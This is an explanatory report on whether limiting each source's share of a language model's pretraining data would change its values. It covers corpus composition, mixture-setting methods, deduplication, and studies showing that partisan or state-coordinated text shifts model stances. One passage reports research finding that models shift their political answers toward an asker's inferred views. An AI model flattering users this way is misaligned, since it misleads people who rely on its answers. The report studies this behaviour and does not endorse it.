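# Does limiting each source's share of the training data change a language model's values?

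## Training data sources and how a model's values are measured

The developer of a large language model decides how much of its training text to take from each source, such as web pages, Wikipedia, books, forums, news publishers and scientific papers. A source's share is the fraction of all training text that comes from it, and a cap is an upper limit on any one source's share. The reasoning behind a cap is similar to that behind media ownership rules, which is that no single supplier should provide most of what an audience reads. Whether a cap would change the finished model's opinions or prejudices is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how developers train models, what "source" means, and how well anyone can measure a model's values.

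### How a model is made

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Training lowers the sum of −log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) over the whole text, so the model learns to assign high probability to text that resembles its training data. This objective does not distinguish facts from opinions. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may answer or may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would.

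Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example conversations, again by predicting tokens. Preference optimization then trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. An older method first trains a separate reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers while keeping it close to the starting model.

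*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an example of how training time is divided. The 32-billion-parameter model was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, followed by two much shorter stages of continued pretraining, one on higher-quality material and one on long documents. These three stages took about 47 days. SFT, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for its own answers, took about nine more. A cap on sources applies to the first 47 days, since the last nine use other data, mostly conversations and tasks.

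### What counts as a source

"Source" can mean a website (such as theguardian.com), a publisher that may run several websites, or an owner that may hold several publishers. It can also mean a collection, which is a named set of documents that somebody gathered. The biggest collection by far is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from many millions of sites.

Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus for Olmo 3, shows how much these meanings can differ. Its developers assembled a pool of 9.97 billion documents, then drew the training mixture from it. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in *Olmo 3*.

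| Collection | Share of documents in the pool | Share of tokens in the pool | Share of tokens in the final mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 97% | 87% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 1.0% | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| GitHub code | 1.7% | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| FineMath (web pages with mathematics) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| arXiv papers | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.067% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

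Common Crawl's share is 97% if one counts documents before the developers adjusted the mix, and 76% if one counts tokens afterwards. The share drops partly because web pages are short and academic PDFs are long, so PDFs make up a larger share of tokens than of documents. The developers also deliberately changed the shares by discarding weak web pages and repeating the code about three times. FineMath is listed separately, but it consists of Common Crawl pages that another team reprocessed. Counting it as Common Crawl raises Common Crawl's share to nearly 79% of the final tokens.

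People tend to cite the document counts. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) compares the 97% of documents that come from Common Crawl with the 0.067% that come from Wikipedia. FineWeb and DCLM, two widely used open datasets, are even more lopsided, with Common Crawl as their only source (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025, *Organize the Web*).

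Individual websites, by contrast, hold small shares of web corpora. In a cleaned 200-billion-token subset of Common Crawl, Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 web domains with more than a thousand documents each, and 14.7 million with fewer. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the largest websites in a random sample of RefinedWeb, another corpus made from Common Crawl. English Wikipedia has the most text, at 0.36% of characters, while the Guardian has 0.12% and the New York Times 0.08%. The top fifteen together hold under 2%. In C4, an older corpus made from Common Crawl, the top thousand websites accounted for only about 8% of tokens, according to Storybench, a journalism site.

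Capping each collection's share of the training data therefore has a different effect from capping each website's share. A 10% cap per collection would require a developer to discard most of Common Crawl, but a 10% cap per website would leave the RefinedWeb sample unchanged.

Quality filters can concentrate a corpus in which no source had a large share. The filter proposed in *Predictive Data Selection* raises Wikipedia's share of the text from 0.36% to 3.12%. Text on narrow subjects is also more concentrated in a few sites than web text as a whole. In *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), a corpus of mathematical web pages, the top hundred of 980,922 domains hold 36% of the characters. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) reports similar concentration on the websites of German universities, where ten domains supply 36% of the tokens in web pages from only 5% of the documents. A source's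 share of the whole corpus, such as 0.1%, therefore doesn't show whether a handful of sites supply most of the training text on a contested subject.

Publishers and owners are harder to count, because all these tallies go by web address, which doesn't reliably show who is behind a text. The lists in *Predictive Data Selection* have separate entries for the desktop and mobile versions of Wikipedia, and for sacred-texts.com with and without the "www". A cap based on such lists would treat one site as two sources, and if one company owned forty local newspapers, it would count them as forty.

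### Four outcomes and their tests

In this report, a model's values are the stable tendencies in its opinions, political lean, stereotypes and refusals. Researchers measure each of these differently.

The most natural way to test a model's opinions is to ask open questions and classify the answers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses 550 questions on eleven topics, drawn from prompts by people in 75 countries, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The model answers each question five times, and GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer's stance on the topic is supportive, opposed or neutral. The model's value on immigration is the set of these three probabilities, each averaged over all the immigration questions. Two of the researchers checked a hundred of GPT-4o's judgements by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

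Researchers usually measure a model's political lean by its agreement with fixed statements. The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, has 62 of them, including "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent picks one of four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and a weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on two axes, economic left to right and social libertarian to authoritarian. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, instead used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. One is that childcare should be free to all parents for at least three days a week, and agreeing with it counts as support for an expanded welfare state. They put each statement in six versions (the original, paraphrases, a negation and an inversion), combined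 those with twelve instructions, and sampled thirty answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a score near zero means the model's answers don't consistently favor either side.

Stereotype tests often use paired sentences that differ only in the group they mention. For example, a test might pair "The old man could not work the phone" with "The young man could not work the phone". The researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences and reports how often the stereotyped one is more probable, with 50% meaning no overall preference. The method works on base models because it doesn't require the model to answer questions. Its weakness is that probability also reflects how common a phrase is, regardless of any stereotype.

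Refusal tests need two lists of requests, one harmful ("How do I get into my neighbour's email account?") and one harmless, preferably including some that merely sound bad ("How do I kill a frozen process on my computer?"). Researchers measure how often the model declines requests from each list, because a model that declines everything would look safe on the harmful list alone. Toxicity tests measure what the model writes when it does not decline. Researchers supply an opening such as "My new neighbours moved in last week and they", let the model continue, and have a classifier score the continuation for insults, threats and slurs.

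### What the tests get wrong

Small differences in wording change the results a great deal. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model the Political Compass Test with ten near-identical phrasings of the opening question. Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant, but each moved further within it than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements.

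The same fault appears with newer models. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with 300 combinations of wording, language and answer format. Most models leaned libertarian-left on average, but the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted their coordinates substantially.

Forcing a model to choose an answer is a separate problem. The Political Compass Test has no neutral option. When Röttger and colleagues left out the instruction to pick an answer, even the model that answered most often, out of ten, gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the statements, and several models gave no valid answers at all. In a sample of these invalid answers, 63% presented arguments for both sides, which is a reasonable position that the test cannot record. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) collects free-text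 answers as well as multiple-choice ones because multiple-choice formats may also pick up a general tendency to agree.

A score near the centre is also ambiguous. Debevc and colleagues shuffle the answer options and average the results, so a model that guesses at random, or always takes the first option, scores at the centre. Experiments that train several models on different source mixtures tend to use small models, because large ones cost too much. Small models are also the most likely to score near the centre because their answers carry no signal. A finding of "no difference between mixtures" could therefore mean only that none of the models understood the questions.

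A model's measured values also depend on who seems to be asking and on the type of question. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave 500 divisive US survey questions to six leading models. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70–77% of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that models lean left on a Swiss policy questionnaire but look centrist, and often just averse to change, when they vote on 48 real Swiss referenda.

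Fixed questionnaires are still useful despite these problems. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends them as a consistent and practical basis for large comparisons, and cites earlier evidence that different questionnaires find the same direction of lean in a model. Testing a cap on each source's share mainly means comparing models. If two models differ only in their training mixture and get identical prompts, many of the distortions should affect both and largely cancel. They stop cancelling when the mixture also changes how well a model follows instructions.

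The most serious gap is in measuring the values of base models. Source shares have their effect during pretraining, which produces the base model, but questionnaires barely work on base models. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama and OLMo base models gave no yes-or-no answers when asked directly, so a bias score could not be calculated. Ceron and colleagues did extract stances from base models, but the signal was weak, and Pythia gave so many invalid answers that the correlation between its stances and its training data was not statistically significant.

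One way to avoid this problem is to measure the model without asking it questions. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measure how well a model predicts the texts of different parties. Their main measure is perplexity, 2 to the power of −(1/L)·log₂ P(t) for a text t of L tokens, where a lower value means a more predictable text. The method works the same way before and after post-training, so it is useful for tracing the effect of pretraining data. But it measures familiarity, so a model trained on many nationalist speeches would predict another one easily and might still argue against it when asked.

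### The question and three answers to it

Suppose a developer limits the share of pretraining tokens that may come from any one source, after defining a source as a website, a publisher, an owner or a collection. The model design, the total number of training tokens and the post-training stay the same. Would the finished model's opinions, political lean, stereotypes and refusals change more than they do when the test is reworded?

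One view is that limiting each source's share changes a model's values, because a model absorbs the outlook of whatever sources dominate its training text. A second view is that values depend on the content of the documents, and the source label is only a weak proxy for that content, so a cap could change the mix of labels without changing the values. A third view is that later training, particularly supervised fine-tuning (SFT), sets a model's stances regardless of the pretraining mixture.

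## What a cap does to a training mixture

To cap sources, a developer first chooses what counts as one source and measures each one's share of the tokens. The developer then removes text from any source above the cap until it is at the cap. If the total number of training tokens must stay the same, the developer replaces the removed text with text from the other sources, in proportion to their shares. This can push another source over the cap, so the developer repeats these steps until no source exceeds it.

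The cap cannot be lower than 1/k, where k is the number of sources, or the shares could not add up to 100%. Dolma 3 has six collections, so the lowest possible cap per collection is 16.7%. A 10% cap would need at least four more collections, no matter how much Common Crawl text the developer removed.

### A worked example

Suppose source A supplies 60% of the tokens, source B 30% and source C 10%, and the cap is 40%. Cutting A to 40% frees 20 percentage points. Dividing them between B and C in proportion to their original shares gives B 15 points and C 5, which raises B to 45%, above the cap. Cutting B to 40% frees 5 more points, which go to C, the only source still below the cap. The final shares are 40%, 40% and 20%.

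The effective number of sources, 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of source i, is one measure of how evenly a mixture is spread. It equals the actual number of sources when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when a single source supplies nearly everything. In the example, the cap raises it from 1/(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 2.17 to 1/(0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 2.78.

Suppose the texts take a stance on immigration, scored from −1 (opposed) to +1 (supportive), and that they average +0.4 in A, +0.3 in B and −0.2 in C. The mixture averages 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.31 before the cap and 0.24 after it. If C's texts averaged +0.3 instead, the same cap would move the average only from 0.36 to 0.34, although the effective number of sources would rise by just as much.

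Both results follow from one formula:

change in average stance = share of text replaced × (average stance of the text added − average stance of the text removed)

In the first case, A loses 20 percentage points of the mixture, and that text averages +0.4. B and C gain 10 points each, so the added text averages +0.05. The overall average therefore changes by 0.20 × (0.05 − 0.40) = −0.07. The change depends on how much the added text differs from the text removed, so even a strict cap barely moves the average if the sources broadly agree.

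This arithmetic assumes that every source contains political text at the same rate, which is rarely true. If C were a news collection with five times as much political text per token as the others, the average stance of the political text would fall from 0.16 to 0.04. If C were a code collection with no political text, the average would fall only from 0.37 to 0.35. The arithmetic also assumes that the developer removes A's text at random. A developer who drops the lowest-quality pages first might remove text whose slant differs from that of the rest of A.

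### Small sources have to repeat

C's share doubled in the example, so if the original mixture already contained all of C's text, the model now trains on that text twice. A developer could meet the cap without repeating any text only by halving the corpus. Out of an original 100 units of text, 20 would remain from A, 20 from B and 10 from C.

The table below applies a 40% cap to the collections in Dolma 3, using the token counts in *Olmo 3*. One pass means the model trains on as many tokens as the pool of available text contains.

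| Collection | Actual share | Share under a 40% cap | Actual passes | Passes under a 40% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 76.1% | 40.0% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 34.0% | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| GitHub code | 6.9% | 17.3% | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| FineMath | 2.6% | 6.4% | 4.5 | 11.2 |
| arXiv papers | 0.9% | 2.1% | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.1% | 0.7 | 1.7 |

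The effective number of sources nearly doubles, from 1.7 to 3.2. But academic papers, code and mathematics replace the removed web pages, and except for some of the papers, this text contains little about contested political subjects. The model would train on about half as much web text, with the same mix of opinions. So this cap would do more to reduce the amount of political text than to balance it.

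It would also require 7.5 passes over the code and 11 over the mathematical web pages. Developers already repeat small sources to keep their shares up. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the OLMo 2 team repeated its Wikipedia data four times in the longest version of its late-stage training mix, which had 300 billion tokens. A source may also need some minimum share before a model learns any facts from it, which is another reason to repeat it.

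A cap creates a mixture in which one scarce source repeats while the rest of the text stays fresh. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. Across more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters, the best number of passes over the scarce source reached 15–20. They suggest that the fresh text keeps the model from memorising the repeated part. The usual rule of thumb, that four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, comes from experiments in which the entire corpus repeats.

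Repeated text still loses value. In their formula, a source with D unique tokens that the model reads r times is worth as much as D × (1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁))) unique tokens, where r₁ is a constant fitted to the training runs. The first few passes count almost as much as new text, and after many passes the value levels off at (1 + r₁) × D. Widening the source can therefore work better than repeating it. When Sedova and colleagues treated high-quality web pages as the scarce source, the top 10% of pages gave a lower prediction error after 30 billion tokens (2.33) than the top 1% repeated more often (2.80). For a cap, the equivalent would be to find more publishers of the scarce kind.

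Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found lower limits, which varied by the kind of text, in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*. The best number of passes was 5–6 for mathematics, 4–5 for code, and 3–4 for Wikipedia and medical text. They also compared repeated text with fresh text while holding a source's share fixed. Four passes over mathematics were almost as good as four times as much unique mathematics, but repeated Wikipedia text became a poor substitute for fresh text after two passes. The two studies disagree on whether the amount of unique text matters. Li and colleagues saw almost no effect, but they only tested sources whose unique text made up at least 2.5% of the training budget. Many of the scarce sources in the other study were much smaller, which may explain part of the disagreement. The 40% cap on Dolma 3 would repeat both code and mathematics more often than Li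 and colleagues' limits allow.

Stricter caps quickly become impractical because they require so much repetition of small collections. At the lowest possible cap for Dolma 3, every collection would supply 16.7% of the tokens, and the model would train on Wikipedia and Wikibooks about 268 times. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured the damage from repetition on that scale. They gave 10% of the training tokens to a repeated set of documents and varied the size of the set, with smaller sets repeated more times. Performance on ordinary held-out text suffered most at intermediate numbers of passes. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was around 155 passes over about 4.5 million tokens, and near that point the model did no better than one trained without repetition on two-thirds of the computing power. By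 contrast, Li and colleagues found that two or four passes over mathematics made little difference to how well models predicted news and scientific papers.

How well repeating data works also depends on the training settings. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that ten passes over a strictly filtered web corpus beat one pass over the original corpus, which was ten times larger. This required stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's internal weights small and so discourages memorising. In a model with 12.6 billion parameters, doubling the weight decay raised the benchmark score after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523. A single pass over ten times as much text of the same quality scored 0.550.

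All of these studies measure prediction error or benchmark scores, so they don't show whether training a model on one political essay ten times changes its opinions more or less than training it on ten different essays that take the same side.

### How developers set shares now

Several existing methods also change the shares of sources, and some produce mixtures that look capped, but their purpose is different from that of a cap.

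Temperature sampling, which developers of multilingual models use to balance languages, raises every share to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The developer chooses τ, the temperature. At τ = 1 nothing changes, and as τ grows the shares approach equality. At τ = 3.33, a common setting, the example's 60%, 30% and 10% become 42%, 34% and 24%. This shrinks the shares of big sources but sets no fixed limit on them or on how often small sources repeat. In *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023), this setting led to more than a hundred passes over the data for the smallest languages in a trillion-token training run.

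UniMax instead aims for equal shares but limits the number of passes over each source. Starting with the smallest source, it allots each one an equal part of the remaining token budget. If using that part would take more than N passes, the source gets exactly N passes and the larger sources divide what is left. With the three example sources, a budget equal to all their text and a limit of two passes, UniMax gives 40%, 40% and 20%, the same mixture as the 40% cap. With a limit of four passes, it gives each source a third. So limiting repetition of small sources can produce the same mixture as limiting the share of large ones, but only a limit on share guarantees that no source dominates.

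*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to set each source's share that is meant to make the model good at predicting every source. The method first trains a small reference model. It then trains a second small model while increasing the weight of whichever sources that model predicts worst relative to the reference model, and uses the average of those weights to train a large model. This can concentrate the mixture in a few sources, which is the opposite of what a cap does. On the Pile, an older corpus with 22 sources, DoReMi raised the share of Common Crawl text from 11% to 61%, and the effective number of sources fell from 11.7 to 2.6. The large model still predicted text from all 22 sources better than a model trained on the original shares, including the sources that had lost share. A more even mixture is therefore not automatically better, even for the small sources.

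When Xie and colleagues made the small model larger, though, most of the extra weight went to a different web collection, so the result is not stable. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) compared the methods on English text with models of 8 billion parameters. DoReMi came last, with an average benchmark accuracy of 65.6%, compared with 65.9% for shares set by hand and 67.1% for UniMax. Parmar and colleagues attributed this to DoReMi giving most of the weight to a single source. At least in that test, spreading the weight more evenly did not reduce capability.

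A third approach predicts the best mixture from many small trial runs. *RegMix* (2024) trains small models on random mixtures and fits a regression that predicts a score from each source's share of the data. It then uses the regression to find the mixture with the best predicted score and trains a large model on that mixture. The mixture it selects therefore depends on the choice of score.

*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), the version behind Olmo 3, comes closest to a cap. It optimises for 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering, but limits each source's share to pⱼ ≤ kNⱼ/R, where pⱼ is the share of source j, Nⱼ is its number of available tokens, R is the total number of training tokens, and k is the maximum number of passes. If code makes up 5% of the available text and R equals all of that text, a 40% share of code would mean eight passes, so k = 4 limits code to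 20%. But the limit rises with the size of the source. With the same k, a source with 60% of the available text would have a limit of 240%, so its share would be unrestricted. A true cap would be easy to add as another constraint of the same kind, pⱼ ≤ c, with the same constant c for every source.

Wettig and colleagues also use regression, but their tool, WebOrganizer, sorts web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing, regardless of source. They trained 512 small models to find the best mixtures for two benchmarks. The mixture for MMLU, a test of school and university knowledge, had more science, history and health, while the one for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had more pages on hobbies and fashion. Combining topics and formats raised average accuracy on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.6%. The choice of unit matters for values because limiting the topic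 of politics would reduce the amount of political text a model trains on, but would remove text from left-wing and right-wing sites alike.

Olmo 3 combines these techniques. Its developers used trial runs to set the shares of collections, of topics within web text and PDFs, and of programming languages within code. Within each web topic, they then repeated the best pages and discarded the worst. In one example from *Olmo 3*, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. The tasks that guided these choices cover science, medicine, mathematics, code and general question answering, but not opinions, stereotypes or political lean.

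*Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) uses "aligning" to mean making a small model assign similar probabilities to text as another model does, not giving it particular values. Models trained on two random samples of the same mixture developed similarly, while models trained on different mixtures (with four times the usual weight on code, or on medical papers) diverged widely. Reweighting clearly changes a model's predictions, though these changes in weight were large and involved very different kinds of text.

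### Deduplication as a cap on copies

Deduplication removes repeated text, so it also works as a cap, though on copies rather than on sources. If 300 local newspapers print the same agency report, deduplication can reduce them to one copy. Standard methods compare wording, so they don't remove articles in which one publisher makes the same argument 300 times in different words. To find those, a developer would need to compare meaning.

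Removing duplicate text greatly shrinks a web corpus. The Olmo 3 team started deduplication with 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. A third step cut repeated passages within the remaining documents, which removed 14% of the text. A website that mostly reprints other people's work can lose nearly all its share of the corpus this way, while a site with original text keeps most of its share.

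Deduplication can also change which source appears to have supplied a text. The Olmo 3 team kept the page that Common Crawl had collected most recently from each group of near-copies, so a news agency's report might count towards whichever newspaper's page was collected last. Parmar and colleagues got better benchmark results when they kept the oldest copy. The choice of copy would therefore affect which publishers exceed a cap.

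Developers often bring repetition back after deduplication. Olmo 3's training data, for example, includes seven copies of its best pages. Fang and colleagues found that repetition can help because, in the web corpus they studied, documents with many copies tended to be better. A model trained on a sample drawn after removing all near-copies scored 28.5% on MMLU, compared with 42.2% for one trained on a random sample, which favours documents with many copies. So deduplication limits how much influence a text gains from being copied, but a later quality filter can restore that influence or give it to other texts.

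### When publishers opt out

Since mid-2023, many large publishers have set something like a cap of zero on their own share of training data, by using a website file called robots.txt to tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what models lose as a result. They removed every site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025 from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, which reduced its tokens by 8%. They then trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one with the blocked sites and one without.

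The model trained with the blocked sites averaged 42.5% on ten general benchmarks, and the model trained without them averaged 42.8%. The researchers then also removed 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of the tokens, and a third model scored 42.6%. These differences are too small to mean much, since the score on one benchmark moved by more than five points between the first two models. On narrower tests, the model trained without the blocked sites did worse with facts from tables and lists and with questions designed to mislead it, and a separate test showed a loss in medical knowledge.

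Fan and colleagues searched the corpus for documents that shared a run of fifty words with the New York Times website. Removing the blocked sites reduced the share of such documents only from 0.354% to 0.267%, because other sites had republished the articles. The balance of topics hardly changed either, with somewhat less news and science and somewhat more personal blogs. The removed text was close to the text that replaced it, so one would expect a small effect under the formula above.

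However, the benchmarks measured capability. A model can learn who won an election equally well from a newspaper or a blog that summarises the newspaper's report, but the two may describe the winner very differently. Models with equal scores on factual questions may therefore answer political questions differently.

### The missing experiment

A limited search found no experiment that trains otherwise identical models with and without a cap on each source's share and then compares their values. Studies of data mixtures vary the shares but measure capability rather than values. Studies of political opinion do measure values, but the models they compare differ in much more than the shares of their sources.

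Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in training data and the stances of the models across eight policy issues. This is consistent with models learning their stances from the training data. But the researchers didn't vary each source's share of that data, so the study doesn't show whether a cap would have changed the models' answers.

The closest thing to a controlled test is a fine-tuning experiment. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) trained models on 200 left-leaning or 200 right-leaning examples about economics and measured how far their views shifted on other subjects. It repeated the training with 200 neutral examples mixed in, mostly about programming and productivity. The left-leaning model's average shift halved, from +0.20 to +0.10, but remained statistically significant in all ten subject areas. The right-leaning model's shift shrank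 even more and remained significant only on the environment and science.

This result complicates the arithmetic of the worked example. Adding examples with no political content changed neither the number of slanted examples nor the average stance of the political text. It did cut the slanted examples' share of the training data from 100% to 50%, and the effect roughly halved. If neutral text dilutes political text this way, a cap could weaken a slant even when the text that replaces what was removed is about code. But a few hundred examples at the end of training may work very differently from trillions of tokens at the start, where almost all the text is already neutral on any given issue.

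A cap changes the sources' shares and also forces small sources to repeat, so comparing one capped model with one uncapped model can't separate the two effects. A proper test would need at least one more model, trained with the capped shares but enough fresh text to avoid repetition. It would also need several training runs of each mixture to show how much values vary by chance.

The cost need not be prohibitive, since researchers already train hundreds of small models on different mixtures to improve benchmark scores. These models are too weak to answer questionnaires, but researchers could use Lerner and Yvon's perplexity measure instead.

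## The case that dominant sources shape a model's values

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate its training text, so when asked about a subject, the model tends to give the kind of answer that was common in the text on that subject. If one supplier wrote most of that text, that supplier's phrasing and judgements become the most probable continuation, even if nobody intended this.

A small source can shape a model's values on a subject, because its influence depends on its share of the text on that subject in the language of the question. If a source supplies a fraction p of all documents and writes about a subject k times as often as the average source, it supplies k × p of the documents on that subject. For example, if a publisher supplies 1% of a corpus and covers the national parliament thirty times as often as the average source, it supplies 30% of the documents about parliament.

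In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues expect an institution to influence a model most when it produces a critical mass of text of a particular kind, words its key ideas consistently (which makes them easy to learn), and writes in a language that has little other training text and that few people speak elsewhere. Governments that control their media often meet all three conditions, and they can also censor competing text.

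### Early experiments with partisan text

In 2023 the evidence for this view came from small models. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2 on six corpora of about the same size. Three contained news (left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning), and three contained Reddit posts (from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums). To avoid creating hateful models, they first used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text.

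The researchers then gave the models the Political Compass Test, which scores social and economic views from −10 to 10, with higher social scores meaning more conservative. RoBERTa fills in blanks rather than writing answers, so they had it complete the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". Its social score moved from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. That corpus was small by today's standards, at about 797,000 posts and 35 million tokens, although the training settings allowed up to 20 passes over it.

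Most of the other shifts were small, though generally in the expected direction. Training RoBERTa for longer, or on more partisan text, did not push it towards the extremes. Feng and colleagues suggest that the first round of pretraining is hard to undo because it used so much more text and time. If so, the small shifts are consistent with the idea that dominant sources matter, since the original training text still dominated.

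The partisan text also affected tasks that don't ask for opinions. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the RoBERTa models to detect hate speech, and the versions trained on left-leaning text were generally better at detecting hatred of minorities. On posts attacking LGBTQ+ people, for instance, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 90.2, compared with 88.9 for the version trained on right-leaning news. The right-leaning versions tended to be better at detecting hatred of men and of white people. These differences were mostly a point or two.

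The same researchers noticed that models in the BERT family, which includes RoBERTa, were more socially conservative than GPT models. They suggested that the BERT models had learned older attitudes from books, while the GPT models had learned from the more liberal web. The two families also differ in design and later training, so the comparison can't establish that each family's dominant source shaped its values.

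These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The models were tiny, and Röttger and colleagues later showed how much answers to the Political Compass Test depend on its wording. Left-leaning and right-leaning forums also discuss different topics, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a corpus's slant from the effect of its topics.

### How much state text is in a training corpus

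Waight and colleagues combined 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles, which earlier research had linked to central government scripts, with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call this text "state-coordinated media". They then searched for it in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open multilingual training corpus built from Common Crawl.

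The search compared sequences of five words. It counted two documents as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.2, which means they share at least a fifth of their sequences if they are equally long and neither repeats a sequence. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above this threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common original, and the other judged that 95% did.

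About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The state's share of the documents on a political subject was therefore up to about fifteen times its share of all the Chinese documents. This ratio is the k in the formula above.

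Waight and colleagues compare the 1.64% with Chinese Wikipedia and find that it is 41 times the share of documents from Wikipedia's web address. This ratio exaggerates the difference because it includes copies of state-coordinated media's text but not copies of Wikipedia's. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, state-coordinated media had about 12 times as many matches as Wikipedia.

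Most matched documents share only some passages with the state text, and many are web pages that combine several unrelated items, so not all of them are propaganda articles. The researchers think most of the overlap comes from standard official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet, and less of it from direct reprints.

Companies that make commercial models don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised state text. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of it, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the continuation nearly matched the original. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as many as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models were therefore very likely trained on such text, but the test doesn't measure how much of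 it was in their training data, because the researchers chose phrases that recur often.

### What the text does to a model

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each from a different set of Chinese documents:

- scripted news
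- unscripted news from the same pool of 46 newspapers, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, without any that resembled state-coordinated media

All versions then received the same supervised fine-tuning on 6,706 mostly English instructions and answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 model that had received only the fine-tuning, and picked the answer more favourable to China. If the extra training had no effect, each version would win about half the comparisons.

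After 6,400 examples of scripted news, or at most 3.3 million tokens, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted news or web pages also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 examples, the model trained on web pages still called China autocratic, the one trained on unscripted news denied it and described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

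The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese. The researchers found the same overall pattern with Llama 3.1. A win rate measures how often an answer is more favourable, not by how much. But when GPT-4o rated each answer separately, the share that reflected well on China also rose.

This is the only one of the paper's six studies that shows cause and effect. The three versions differed only in their training documents, so the documents must have caused the differences between them. This evidence is much better than that from the partisan corpora of 2023, because the two sets of news covered similar subjects.

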